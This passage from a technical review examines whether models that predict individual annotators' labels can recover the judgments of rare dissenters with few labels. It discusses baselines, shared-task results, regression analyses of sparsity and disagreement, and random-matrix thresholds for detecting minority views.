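But a combined recall of 50% could mean that the model predicts half of each dissenter's objections, or that it predicts nearly all the objections of people who share their views with many others in the pool and none from people like Ines, who share theirs with no one. A few prolific dissenters could also supply most of the labels. Combined recall can't show whether the model has recovered Ines's own judgments, but reporting recall separately for common and rare views would at least show whether it misses people like her.

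If researchers use the test labels to identify dissenters, the pooled group will include ordinary raters whose labeling mistakes happened to fall in the test set. Lowmanstone and colleagues avoid this by calculating each rater's disagreement score from the training labels only.

### Can the model beat the item's mean rating?

Suppose a researcher hides Ines's label for the bad novel and leaves Ruth's and Omar's in the training data. The simplest prediction for Ines is the average of their answers. This item-mean baseline regresses every rater fully to the group, so everyone gets the same prediction for an item. The average for the whole pool has the lowest squared error of any prediction that ignores who is rating.

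Any per-rater model should be compared with the item mean, because much of a label's predictability comes from the item. Nearly everyone condemns keeping the cash from the wallet, and a model gets credit for predicting that Ines does too. A model that can't beat the item mean has a score that provides no evidence that it has learned about individuals.

This baseline is harder to beat than it sounds. Lowmanstone and colleagues included it among their 15 algorithms as "Example Mean". It has no trained parameters, but on some datasets it outperformed all the others, including versions of a model with more than 1.6 billion parameters. Overall, though, most families of algorithms did better than simple averages.

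A tougher baseline would add each rater's average deviation to the item mean, to account for how strict the rater is in general. A model that also beats this baseline has probably learned something about which items the rater sees differently. Neither baseline works for a text that nobody has rated. For such a text, the fair comparison is a model that predicts the majority label from the text.

### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

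*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition in which one task was to predict individual raters' labels. The four datasets covered irony, sarcasm, paraphrase and whether one statement follows from another, so none tested moral judgment. For irony and inference, the organizers scored entries by the share of wrong predictions on each item, averaged over items. An irony item could have from 2 to 21 raters, so one wrong prediction could count for as much as half of an item's score or as little as a twenty-first. For ratings on a scale, the organizers used the average absolute error as a share of the scale's range.

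The irony results show why simple baselines matter. Giving every rater the most frequent label in the training data, without reading the text, produced an error rate of 31.6%, compared with 28.9% for the winning system. No other entry did significantly better than the baseline. Leonardelli and colleagues suggest that the large number of raters, 506, may be the reason. On the inference data, where the same four people labeled the items and explained their answers, the best system's error rate was 12.4%, compared with 34.5% for the baseline.

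The competition did not score dissenting labels separately, so the error rate can't show whether a system led on irony by predicting dissent or by making fewer mistakes about what most people think. The winners' own tests in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) have the same limitation. Showing the model only one example of a rater's past labels, instead of many, raised the irony error from 28.9% to 30.5%, so the examples helped on average. Every rater in the competition's test data had also appeared in training.

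Results for dissenting labels alone are hard to find elsewhere too. *Hypernetworks for Perspectivist Adaptation* (2025) uses the three measures from Mokhberian and colleagues. Lowmanstone and colleagues relate error to how often each rater disagrees with others. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026) studies how readers connect sentences when no word such as "because" states the link. It sorts raters into three groups by how closely their labels follow the majority and reports notably worse predictions for the low-agreement group. Grouping by rater still mixes a dissenter's objections with that person's many labels that match everyone else's.

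*What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) analyzes sexism in Arabic comments, with some results broken down by how far the raters of a comment agreed. These results come closer to showing whether dissent was recovered, because when three raters split two to one, one label in three is a dissent. A model that always gave the majority label would therefore have an error rate of one third on those comments. A lower rate would mean that a model had correctly predicted more dissents than it had falsely predicted, but the rate alone isn't enough to work out either number.

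Calculating both numbers requires no new data, only the model's prediction for each rater on each item, which researchers don't always publish. *Hypernetworks for Perspectivist Adaptation* could not compute per-rater F1 for one baseline because the individual predictions had not been released. The LeWiDi-2025 organizers have published their test labels, so any team that kept its predictions could still calculate its recall on dissenting labels.

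## Is it having few labels, or disagreeing, that makes a rater hard to predict?

Ines has labeled few acts, and on one subject she disagrees with almost everyone. If a per-rater model predicts her badly, either could be the cause. The cause matters because a researcher can ask her for more labels but shouldn't ask her to change her views to match the majority.

Across the studies below, prediction error is more consistently linked to disagreement than to a low label count. Label counts may still matter for someone like Ines, because the studies mostly examine the two separately and their test data include almost no one with only a few labels.

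### Giving a model more labels, or fewer

The simplest test is to change the amount of data and retrain, which Sarumi and colleagues did on subsets of seven datasets. In one set of 1,260 trials, they held the number of raters fixed, at 50 or fewer, and varied how many labels each rater contributed. They measured each model's gain as the percentage increase in F1 over a model that receives only the text. The gain correlated with the number of labels per rater at R = 0.47, so label counts account for about 22% of the variation in gains. On most datasets, the gain leveled off after a couple of hundred labels per rater.

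Another set of trials varied the number of raters. In pools of 18 raters or fewer, the gain correlated more strongly with the number of labels (R = 0.42) than with the number of texts (0.18) or raters (0.16). In larger pools, none of these correlations was significant. The clearest evidence that label counts matter therefore comes from pools much smaller than a typical crowdsourced one, such as MD-Agreement's pool of 819 raters.

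These trials also increased every rater's labels together, so going from 50 labels each to 100 doubled the training set for all 14 raters. The text-only model receives the same extra texts, which makes the comparison fairer, but a per-rater model also learns from the extra labels how raters in general differ. The correlation of 0.47 therefore applies when everyone has few labels. A per-rater model might predict Ines better if she had few labels but many other raters had plenty.

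The results on the full datasets show how much else matters:

| Dataset | Raters | Mean labels per rater | F1, text only | F1, separate output layers | F1, best rater embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gab Hate Corpus (hate speech) | 18 | 4,807 | 68.5 | 70.5 | 76.5 |
| GoEmotions (emotions in comments) | 82 | 2,576 | 68.6 | 68.3 | 70.2 |
| ConvAbuse (abuse of chatbots) | 8 | 1,521 | 85.9 | 82.3 | 88.6 |
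| HS-Brexit (hate speech) | 6 | 1,120 | 68.6 | 71.7 | 77.6 |
| ArMIS (misogyny in Arabic tweets) | 3 | 943 | 61.7 | 56.6 | 62.5 |
| MD-Agreement (offensive tweets) | 819 | 66 | 73.0 | 75.7 | 77.7 |
| Reddit verdicts | 2,500 | 47 | 53.3 | 53.5 | 60.4 |

The gains from rater embeddings don't shrink toward the bottom of the table, as they would if they depended only on the number of labels per rater. GoEmotions raters gave about 40 times as many labels as MD-Agreement raters, but their gain is a third as large (1.6 points against 4.7). The Reddit commenters gave the fewest labels, and their gain of 7.1 points is the third largest. The datasets differ in many other ways, so this doesn't refute the correlation within each dataset, but it does mean that the number of labels per rater is a poor guide to how well a model will do on a new task.

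The Reddit row also shows how much a model's design matters when labels are scarce. Given the same verdicts, separate output layers barely improve on the text-only model, while a user token combined with the composite embedding (built from the texts each person judged) improves on it by seven points.

GoEmotions allows a cleaner comparison because the same 82 raters judged the same comments for six emotions, so each rater has the same number of labels for every emotion. The table below shows Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect.

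| Emotion | Agreement (alpha) | F1, text only | F1, user token | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | 0.35 | 71.1 | 73.1 | 2.0 |
| Sadness | 0.29 | 69.7 | 70.6 | 0.9 |
| Surprise | 0.28 | 70.2 | 71.1 | 0.9 |
| Anger | 0.27 | 67.9 | 69.6 | 1.7 |
| Joy | 0.26 | 69.2 | 69.9 | 0.7 |
| Disgust | 0.21 | 64.3 | 66.9 | 2.6 |

F1 is highest for fear, where raters agree most, and lowest for disgust, where they agree least. Knowing who the rater is also improves F1 most for disgust. But emotions differ in how common they are and how plainly people express them, which could affect both agreement and F1.

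This explains much of why the studies in this section reach different conclusions. Disagreement strongly affects total error, because a guess based on other people's answers fails when people differ. The number of labels a rater gave affects how much a model can improve on that guess. Studies that measure total error therefore tend to find that disagreement matters, while those that measure improvement are more likely to find an effect of label counts.

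*QuMAB* (Zhang, Lian and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of losing data directly, by deleting labels at random. Its model gives each rater a learned vector and has these vectors exchange information before it makes predictions. The two datasets contain ten people's impressions of 4,300 street photographs, such as how safe or lively a place looks, and 13 people's judgments of the emotion shown in film and television clips. With 40% of the labels deleted, the model's accuracy fell by an average of 20.4% of its original value, while that of the strongest competing model, PADL, fell by 27.4%. On the clips, accuracy fell from 84% to 66% for QuMAB's model and from 79% to 58% for PADL.

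These losses are large, even though each rater still had about 2,580 labels for the photographs or roughly 580 to 3,100 for the clips. In the trials by Sarumi and colleagues, most gains leveled off at far fewer labels, so the point where extra labels stop helping apparently depends on the task and the model. Neither the photograph dataset nor the clip dataset involves moral judgment, and every rater in both had more labels than a typical crowd worker.

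Zhang and colleagues attribute their model's smaller loss to the exchange between raters. When they switched off this exchange and used the full data, accuracy on the clips fell from 84% to 73%. This supports the idea that a model can make up for some missing labels by using information from other raters.

Their results for individual raters on the clips don't fit any simple rule about label counts. Ten people gave about 1,000 labels each, and the model predicted them with 92% to 95% accuracy. The other three gave over 5,000 each, and accuracy for them was 59%, 61% and 40%. Having more labels surely didn't make these three harder to predict. They may have labeled more difficult clips or used the categories differently, and whatever the cause, it outweighed the benefit of having about five times as many labels.

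### Comparing raters in the same pool

Ines is more like a rater with few labels in a mixed pool. Mokhberian and colleagues made this kind of comparison using two accuracy gaps, one for the quarter of raters furthest from the majority and one for the quarter with the fewest labels.

| Dataset | Quarter compared with the rest | Gap, majority-label model | Gap, separate output layers | Gap, AART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
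| MD-Agreement | Furthest from the majority | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| MD-Agreement | Fewest labels | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Irony | Furthest from the majority | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Irony | Fewest labels | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Second set of offensive tweets | Furthest from the majority | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Second set of offensive tweets | Fewest labels | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

On MD-Agreement, both per-rater designs halve the gap for raters far from the majority. On the second set of tweets, they cut it by about three quarters or more. On irony, the improvement is no larger than the variation between repeated runs. The two designs are about equally good at reducing this gap, so the problem with separate layers is specific to raters with few labels.

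The majority-label model is a useful baseline for that second problem because it ignores who the rater is, so having few labels can't affect its predictions. Its gap of 0.03 on MD-Agreement must come from something else, such as sparse raters having slightly less typical opinions or harder tweets. Compared with that baseline, the gap is 0.11 larger with separate layers and 0.03 larger with AART. AART's shared output layer and penalized embeddings apparently avoid most of the effect of having few labels, but perhaps not all of it.

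Mokhberian and colleagues conclude that AART is more equitable toward sparse raters than either alternative. That fits the results on two of the three datasets, though the difference on the irony dataset is tiny. On the third, MD-Agreement, which has the most raters and the most uneven contributions, the majority-label model's gap is half of AART's.

The gap can grow even when AART predicts sparse raters' labels better than the majority model does. Suppose the majority model correctly predicts 72% of sparse raters' labels and 75% of everyone else's, and AART raises these figures to 75% and 81%. The gap then doubles from 3 points to 6. This pattern is plausible because AART did raise the average F1 per rater on MD-Agreement from 66.8 to 69.7, but we can't confirm it from the gaps alone.

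More importantly for Ines, the comparison doesn't give a separate result for raters who are in both quarters. The narrower gap for dissenters could come entirely from those who labeled many items, since the model can learn from those labels where they differ. Their labels would also be enough to train a separate output layer, which may be why that design does as well as AART.

The artificial dissenters in the same study don't provide the missing evidence. Each one labeled an eighth of the items and contradicted the majority on all of them. On MD-Agreement, that is more than 1,200 tweets, about twenty times the average for real raters. The clean separation of their embeddings shows that AART can detect an extreme pattern from abundant data, but it is little evidence about how AART represents a person who labeled ten items and objected to two.

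### Forty-six datasets and one regression

Lowmanstone and colleagues examined both explanations in a single analysis. They collected 46 English datasets from 16 sources, with ratings of hate speech, humor, politeness, emotion and more, and trained 15 algorithms on each. The algorithms fall into six families: two kinds of recommender system, separate output layers with various text encoders, a model with a small network for each rater, a pretrained model for tables called TabFM, and simple averages. The researchers then examined which raters' labels were predicted with the largest errors.

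For algorithm *m*, dataset *d* and rater *a*, their regression is

*Y<sub>mda</sub>* = α<sub>*md*</sub> + β<sub>*D*</sub>*Z<sup>D</sup><sub>da</sub>* + β<sub>*S*</sub>*Z<sup>S</sup><sub>da</sub>* + γ*Z<sup>C</sup><sub>da</sub>* + ε<sub>*mda*</sub>.

*Y* is the normalized squared error on that rater's test labels. The term α<sub>*md*</sub> is a separate baseline for each combination of algorithm and dataset. The regression therefore compares raters only with others in the same dataset under the same algorithm, so an easy dataset or a weak algorithm can't distort the result.

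*Z<sup>D</sup>* is the rater's disagreement score, or how often other raters of the same items gave a different answer. *Z<sup>S</sup>* is sparsity, the share of the dataset's texts that the rater left unlabeled. *Z<sup>C</sup>* is the logarithm of one plus the rater's number of test labels. The regression expresses all three in standard deviations from the dataset's mean. β<sub>*D*</sub> is the extra error that goes with one more standard deviation of disagreement when the other two stay the same, and β<sub>*S*</sub> is the equivalent for sparsity.

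| | Coefficient | 95% confidence interval | One-sided *p*, adjusted for two tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement (β<sub>*D*</sub>) | 0.025 | 0.016 to 0.033 | 0.00000004 |
| Sparsity (β<sub>*S*</sub>) | 0.001 | −0.001 to 0.003 | 0.158 |

When both labels and predictions are yes or no, normalized squared error is the share of wrong predictions. A rater one standard deviation above average in disagreement would have 2.5 more errors per hundred labels than an average rater, and a rater two standard deviations above would have five more. On a five-point scale, each standard deviation of disagreement adds about 0.4 to the squared error. These increases are moderate, but they appear across a wide range of tasks and models.

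The researchers had expected sparsity to increase error too, and they describe the lack of a clear effect as unintuitive. To check whether a few unusual datasets or algorithms were responsible, they repeated the analysis 10,000 times with random selections of the 16 dataset families and also left out each algorithm family in turn. Disagreement was still linked to higher error, and sparsity still had no clear effect.

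From this they suggest that people who withhold data from personalized systems are unlikely to get much worse predictions, though they acknowledge that a correlational study can't confirm it. That may well be right for most people, but several features of the analysis make it weak evidence about dissenters with very few labels.

### How a cost of sparsity could go unseen

The regression gives more weight to raters with more test labels, so it mainly compares raters who already have enough data. In the full MD-Agreement dataset, raters have a mean of 66 labels and a standard deviation of 144, so a label picked at random comes from someone with about 380 labels on average (66 + 144²/66). Sarumi and colleagues saw most gains level off at a couple of hundred labels.

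The same thing happens across datasets. In 20 of the 46 datasets, the average rater gave fewer than five labels. Ten of these contain emotional ratings of 100 texts by 500 people, who average about 1.7 labels each. Based on the sizes Lowmanstone and colleagues list, these 20 datasets supply only about 8% of the collection's labels. At the other extreme, seven datasets of rated news headlines have six raters who labeled everything, so sparsity doesn't vary there.

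The scale for sparsity adds to the problem. It is linear in the number of labels, so the step from 1 label to 66 counts for less in the regression than the step from 66 to 210. In MD-Agreement, the first step is less than half a standard deviation and the second is a whole one. But the shrinkage formula suggests that the first step matters far more. With the ratio of 4 used earlier, the weight on a rater's own record rises from 0.20 at 1 label to 0.94 at 66, and then only to 0.98 at 210.

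The control for test labels could absorb part of any remaining effect. Raters with many training labels usually have many test labels too, so the logarithm of the test count is a rough measure of the logarithm of the training count. If error depends on the logarithm of the training count, which is more plausible than a linear relationship, γ could absorb much of the effect that β<sub>*S*</sub> is supposed to detect. It wouldn't absorb everything, since two raters with one test label each can have very different numbers of training labels.

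Having few labels may also reduce accuracy more for dissenters like Ines than for other raters. The regression assumes the reduction is the same for everyone, because it adds the effects of disagreement and sparsity with no term for their combination. But the reduction should be larger for dissenters when a model shrinks its estimates. In the earlier example, with shrinkage, the model's accuracy for the average rater was 99% with either one label or sixteen, while its accuracy for Ines rose from 7% to 93%.

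An average over all raters could easily hide such harm. The confidence interval includes an increase in error of as much as 0.003 per standard deviation of sparsity. If sparsity harmed only one rater in ten, the error for each of those raters could rise by 0.03 per standard deviation, which is more than the measured increase for disagreement. A regression with an interaction term, the product of *Z<sup>D</sup>* and *Z<sup>S</sup>*, would test this without new data.

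The algorithms that predict simple averages are a less likely explanation. Predicting an item's mean rating doesn't use the rater's own labels, so including it favors the conclusion that disagreement hurts prediction and sparsity doesn't. But these algorithms have only a sixth of the weight, and leaving them out did not significantly change either coefficient.

Finally, nobody assigned raters their label counts at random. Some people label one batch, find the work unpleasant and leave. Others stay for months and may become more consistent, or faster and more careless. If prolific raters were harder to predict for reasons unrelated to their label counts, that could cancel a real benefit from having more of their labels. The three busiest raters of film clips suggest this is possible. Lowmanstone and colleagues point out that they didn't measure the effect of removing a rater's training labels.

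The trials by Sarumi and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues removed labels from every rater. To settle the question for Ines, a researcher would have to delete labels from some raters at random, keep all the other raters' labels, and compare the loss for dissenters with the loss for typical raters. The closest test in the studies covered so far is the one the LeWiDi winners ran with one past label per rater, but its result is also an average over all raters.

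### How much of the disagreement penalty is about dissent?

The link between disagreement and prediction error is well supported, but some link was almost inevitable, because any pull toward the majority produces errors where raters dissent. We would like to know how much smaller the added error on dissenting labels is when the prediction comes from a per-rater model rather than the item's mean rating.

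The pooled coefficient can't show whether the penalty differs between families. The checks that left out one family at a time can't either, because they wouldn't detect even a large difference. If the penalty were twice as large for the simple averages as for each other family, leaving out the averages would lower the coefficient only from 0.025 to about 0.021, well within the confidence interval.

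Careless raters inflate the penalty for disagreement. Someone who clicks at random on yes-or-no questions disagrees with others half the time, and no model can predict more than half of their labels. Suppose, using invented but plausible numbers, that other raters average 20% disagreement and 15% error, and that the standard deviation of disagreement across all raters is 10 percentage points. If 2.5% of raters clicked at random, they would produce a coefficient of about 0.025, even if disagreement and error were unrelated among the other raters.

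Lowmanstone and colleagues say they relied on each dataset's creators to ensure that labels reflected people's real judgments. Neither they nor Mokhberian and colleagues solve the problem of telling noise from dissent.

The disagreement score is imprecise in two ways, which probably make its coefficient smaller than it would be with a better measure. A person with one training label and two co-raters can only score 0, 0.5 or 1, and such a crude score obscures the relationship between disagreement and error. The score also counts any difference as disagreement. On the headline data, where one scale runs from 0 to 200, two people who answered 100 and 101 are counted as disagreeing as much as two who answered 0 and 200. There is no good way to tell from these results whether these problems outweigh the opposite effect of careless raters.

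### The raters nobody tests

Testing a model on a rater requires holding out some of that rater's labels, so studies of sparse raters exclude those with the fewest. The Reddit data are the most extreme case. Sarumi and colleagues kept 2,500 of the original 86,000 commenters, a 3% share that wrote over a third of the verdicts. The 83,500 they left out wrote about 2.5 each. The score of 60.4 therefore measures how well a model predicts the forum's most active members, and a commenter with 47 verdicts has few labels only compared with paid raters.

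Other exclusions are harder to spot. Mokhberian and colleagues put 50% of the items in the training set and 25% in the test set. If a rater had no labels in the training set, they moved that rater's items into it. A rater with only one label therefore never appears in the test set, while a rater with two appears there about 25% of the time and a rater with ten about 94% of the time. As a result, some of the quarter of raters with the fewest labels contribute little or nothing to the accuracy measured for that group.

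Lowmanstone and colleagues hold out only 5% of labels, which makes the filter stronger. A rater with five labels has at most a 23% chance of having one in the test set, and a rater with ten has at most a 40% chance. One version of TabFM can't run when a rater has a single training label, so the researchers used that label as its prediction. This happened for 1.81% of its predictions, which also suggests that very sparse raters are rare in the results.

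Each exclusion is sensible by itself, but together they mean that "few labels" in this research usually means dozens, while the typical Reddit commenter has one or two. The finding that sparsity does little harm may hold only above some number of labels, and none of these studies has enough people with very few labels to find that number.

### When every rater labels everything

If dissenters are hard to predict mainly because they labeled few items, they should be easier to predict when every rater labels every item. *What Majority Labels Hide* comes close to testing this. Its dataset has 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. For each dialect, the same three native speakers judged whether each comment was sexist, so each rater has more than 2,000 labels.

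The nine raters were also careful, so random clicking can't explain much of their disagreement. The researchers hid comments with a clear correct answer among the others, and each rater got between 95% and 100% of them right. When the researchers repeated 96 comments in later batches, raters gave the same answer 93.4% of the time on average.

The three raters still split two to one on 34% of comments, so about 11% of all labels are dissents. After the researchers set aside data for validation and testing, a model trained on one dialect had roughly 1,500 labels from each rater, including about 145 to 195 dissents on average, compared with about eleven dissents for the average MD-Agreement rater. Two of Ines's three shortages, of labels and of dissenting labels, therefore don't apply here.

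The researchers trained Arabic text encoders in three ways: on the majority label, on the proportion of raters who said "sexist", and with a separate output layer for each rater. On all three dialects together, separate layers reduced the average distance between the predicted and real split of votes from 0.496 to 0.447, where 0 is a perfect match and 2 is the worst possible. F1 for the majority label barely changed, from 0.765 to 0.774.

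But the models made a disproportionate share of their errors on comments the raters disagreed about, and neither separate layers nor training on proportions reliably identified those comments. A model can reduce the average distance without identifying them, for example by doing better on unanimous comments. So even with about 1,500 labels from each of three careful raters, the models often failed to predict when one would disagree with the other two.

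Some of this difficulty comes from the comments rather than the raters. The encoders tended to miss implicit and prescriptive sexism, and GPT-5.6 Terra, a general-purpose language model in the same comparison, tended to flag religious advice about modesty as sexist. A model that misinterprets such a comment will make errors on it whoever the rater is. Raters also sometimes choose the wrong label by mistake. If these slips were equally likely on every comment, the raters' 93.4% consistency would mean that roughly a quarter of the recorded dissents were slips, which no model could predict.

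Sarumi and colleagues' results on ArMIS suggest the same thing. Its three raters, a moderate woman, a liberal woman and a conservative man, each labeled all 943 tweets. The best rater embedding scored only 0.8 points above the text-only model, and separate output layers scored five points below it. Part of the reason could be that 943 tweets are very few for training an encoder.

HS-Brexit, however, has only 1,120 tweets, and the gain there was nine points. Its six raters were three Muslim immigrants to the United Kingdom and three people with a Western background. HS-Brexit and ArMIS differ in language and subject, so the contrast proves little, but the HS-Brexit raters, unlike the ArMIS raters, may have had other people in the pool who saw things their way. Dissenters in the Arabic YouTube data don't have this either, because a two-to-one split among three raters leaves the dissenter alone.

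## What happens when only a few raters share a view?

A pool of more than three raters might include others who, like Ines, reject kind lies. A model could use their labels to predict hers, but it would first have to identify those raters.

Suppose there are 1,000 raters and 200 items, 40 of them about kind lies. Twelve raters, including Ines, object to such lies. As before, an ordinary rater calls a kind lie "wrong" 27% of the time, and a dissenter does 73% of the time. Each rater labels ten random items (5%), about two of which concern kind lies.

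Ines calls both of the kind lies she labeled "wrong", and the model looks for other raters who gave the same answer to the same items. On average, the eleven other dissenters give 1.1 labels on those two items, of which 0.8 match hers. The 988 ordinary raters give 99 labels, of which 27 match by chance. The model therefore finds 33 ordinary raters for every dissenter who agrees with her. As a group, these matching raters call other kind lies "wrong" about 28% of the time, so copying them amounts to predicting the ordinary view.

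Designers of recommender systems, which suggest films or products based on the choices of similar customers, call people who are hard to match "gray sheep." *Leveraging Deep Learning Techniques on Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems* (2023) uses the term for users who are unlike the majority, while *Scientific Paper Recommendation Systems* (2022) uses it for users who don't consistently agree or disagree with any reference group. Someone who always disagrees with the majority is a gray sheep only under the first definition, because their disagreement is consistent and a system can predict their choices well by reversing the majority's. Ines would fit the second definition if no other raters shared her views. She agrees with ordinary raters about theft but disagrees with them about lies, so neither copying nor reversing their answers would predict hers on both topics.

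There is little evidence on how to serve such users. *Scientific Paper Recommendation Systems* found no recent system in its field that mentioned the problem. *A session-based song recommendation approach involving user characterization* (2020) also found few studies, and adds that a large number of users with unusual tastes can lower the quality of recommendations for everyone. It describes one proposal that uses clustering to identify the gray sheep, then bases their recommendations on their own profiles instead of on similar users. This worked in a simulation. Most other remedies it describes need information about the users or the items, which for moral labels would mostly be the text of the items.

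### The commonest disagreements come first

A low-rank model fits patterns across the whole table, so it can combine many pieces of weak evidence without having to match raters in pairs. But it can represent only a few patterns, and the fit with the lowest squared error keeps the largest ones.

We can measure the size of a pattern by adding up squared deviations. If *k* raters differ from everyone else by δ on *m* items, the size is *k* × *m* × δ². Here δ is in units of the random error in a single label, so δ = 1 means a difference of one standard deviation. That is close to the gap between 27% and 73%. Suppose the table contains three disagreements, each involving different raters and different items:

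| Disagreement | Raters who differ | Items | Size, with δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | 300 | 60 | 18,000 |
| Manners | 200 | 50 | 10,000 |
| Kind lies | 12 | 40 | 480 |

A model limited to two patterns uses them for theft and manners. It captures 98% of the real disagreement in the table, but it predicts the ordinary view for all twelve dissenters on all 40 lies. Allowing a third pattern could fix this, but that pattern may be noise.

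### How many dissenters make a visible pattern?

Even a table of random errors has a largest pattern, because some raters and items line up by chance. With *N* raters, *M* items and errors of variance 1, its size is about (√*N* + √*M*)², or 2,094 for the table above. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, worked out what happens in a very large table when a real pattern lies beneath the noise. In the units used here, a real pattern of size *S* shows up in the data with an apparent size of

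(*N* + *S*)(*M* + *S*) / *S*, provided that *S* > √(*NM*).

If *S* is smaller than √(*NM*), the largest pattern in the data is no larger than it would be without dissenters, and it is essentially unrelated to the dissenters' real pattern.

For 1,000 raters and 200 items, the threshold √(*NM*) is about 447. With 40 items and δ = 1, eleven dissenters make a pattern of size 440, so it takes twelve, with a pattern of size 480, to pass the threshold. The twelve dissenters' pattern has an apparent size of 2,097, barely above the 2,094 that noise alone produces.

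This assumes that every rater labels every item. Suppose instead that each cell has a label with probability *p*. We can subtract the ordinary answer from each label and put zeros in the blanks. The average deviation in the dissenters' cells then falls from δ to *p*δ, and the error variance across the table falls from 1 to about *p*. If we divide everything by √*p* to bring the error variance back to 1, the deviation becomes √*p* × δ, and the condition becomes

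*k* × *m* × δ² > √(*NM*) / *p*.

When 5% of cells are filled, the right-hand side is about 8,944, and the pattern needs 224 dissenters, which is more than a fifth of the pool.

If we move *p* to the other side, the condition for δ = 1 is that *p* × *k* × *m*, the number of labels dissenters gave on the disputed items, must exceed √(*NM*), here 447. Twelve dissenters with 40 such labels each supply 480. At 5%, 224 dissenters with two each supply 448. In this respect, more dissenting labels from each person can make up for fewer dissenters, and vice versa.

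All three datasets with moral or related judgments would have far too little data on a rare view. The next table assumes that 1% of raters hold the view, that it affects 10% of the items, and that δ = 1.

| Dataset | Labels needed from dissenters on disputed items | Labels they would supply | Share of the pool that would have to hold the view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit verdicts | 42,500 | 327 | 130% (impossible) |
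| MD-Agreement | 2,970 | 54 | 55% |
| Social Chemistry subset | 200 | 20 | 10% |

The shortfall is largest in the Reddit data, even though that pool would include the most people with the rare view. In MD-Agreement, the view would form a visible pattern only if most raters held it.

Passing the threshold doesn't mean that a model has recovered the view. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi also give formulas for how closely the estimated pattern matches the real one, on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). These are the results for the full table of 1,000 raters and 200 items:

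| Dissenters | Match on which items are disputed | Match on who dissents |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| 50 | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.79 |

With twelve dissenters, the model can just detect that a pattern exists, but it gives almost no information about who the dissenters are. If only 5% of cells were filled, matching the figures in the row for 24 would take 480 dissenters.

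Nadakuditi (2013), in *OptShrink*, calculated how much weight a model should give each estimated pattern to come as close as possible to the truth. Below the threshold the best weight is zero, so the most accurate choice is to ignore the pattern and predict the ordinary view. Above it, an ordinary low-rank fit always gives the pattern too much weight. The weight is about 1.7 times what it should be with 50 dissenters in the full table, and about 33 times with twelve, in which case the model would add mostly noise to everyone's predictions. Nadakuditi also shows that a common penalty for low-rank models, which reduces the strength of every pattern by the same amount, can't suit both weak and strong patterns, so a researcher who tunes it for large disagreements will handle small ones badly.

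### What the calculation leaves out

The largest simplification is that the table contains labels but no text. A text encoder may already place the 40 lies close together, so the model doesn't have to learn that they belong together. This helps a lot when there are many labels. In the full table, Ines's 40 labels on lies would have an average deviation of 1 with a standard error of 0.16, so she would stand out even if no other rater shared her view.

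Knowing the topic helps much less when Ines has only two labels on lies. The standard error is then 0.71, and about 8% of ordinary raters would deviate as far as she does by chance, which is nearly 80 people in a pool of 1,000. Knowing the topic makes it possible to define the pattern without other raters who share her view, but placing Ines on it still requires enough labels from her.

The calculation also treats the ordinary answer to each item as known, which makes it too optimistic. If the model has to estimate that answer by averaging all the raters' labels, the dissenters pull the average toward their own view, and the number needed at 5% rises from 224 to about 338. However, the threshold applies to methods that look for the strongest pattern in the whole table, and a method that also used the fact that few people hold a rare view might do better. The formulas are exact only in the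 limit of infinitely large tables, so the difference between eleven and twelve dissenters shouldn't be taken literally.

### One unusual user among eight

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few studies that report results for an individual dissenter. It compares eight methods for predicting which of two chatbot responses a user prefers. In Personal-LLM, one of its three datasets, the "users" are eight existing reward models, which are programs that score responses. User 8 agrees with the majority vote only 33% of the time, while the most typical user agrees 93% of the time.

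The table below gives accuracy for this user and the average for the other seven.

| Method | User 8 | Other seven users |
|---|---|---|
| One shared model for everyone | 0.35 | 0.77 |
| A separate model for each user | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Personalized RM, which pools users | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| Variational Preference Learning | 0.35 | 0.77 |
| Group Preference Optimization (GPO) | 0.81 | 0.71 |

The shared model does worse than chance for user 8, but a separate model works well. Personalized RM learns a vector for each user and trains one model on everyone's choices. It scores about 6 points higher than separate models for the typical users but 14 points lower for user 8. Its average over all eight users is 3 points higher, so a researcher who looked only at the average would prefer it.

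The shared model gets 65% of user 8's choices wrong, so reversing all its predictions would give an accuracy of 0.65, compared with 0.57 for Personalized RM. Personalized RM may do worse than this crude correction because part of its training loss rewards it for predicting everyone's choices with a single generic user vector, which probably pulls the shared layers toward the majority.

Variational Preference Learning, which turns a user's past choices into a vector, gets the same score as the shared model, to two decimal places, for all eight users, so the vectors apparently had no effect. GPO also reads examples of a user's choices, and its 0.81 is the best result for user 8. This suggests that learning across users can work for a dissenter, but one number is weak evidence. GPO was worse than chance for two of the other users (0.46 and 0.49), and Dong and colleagues don't comment on its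 success with user 8.

Pooling can backfire when data are limited, as it does in P-SOUPS, another of their datasets. Its simulated users have opposite preferences about style, expertise and detail, so they disagree on nearly every comparison. With 1,000 training comparisons, separate models averaged 0.74 and Personalized RM only 0.55. With 10,000, Personalized RM scored higher, 0.83 to 0.79. A model needs a lot of data to learn which users to treat separately, and even 1,000 comparisons is far more than the typical crowd worker provides.

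Dong and colleagues also tested new users on Personal-LLM, with 30 to 300 comparisons each:

| Method for a new user | 30 comparisons | 100 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model, no adaptation | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Use the model of the most similar existing user | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Train the shared model further on the new user | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| GPO | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Separate models trained on these users' full data reached 0.85, so GPO came close with only 30 comparisons. Copying the most similar user barely helped even with 300 comparisons, presumably because there were so few existing users to choose from.

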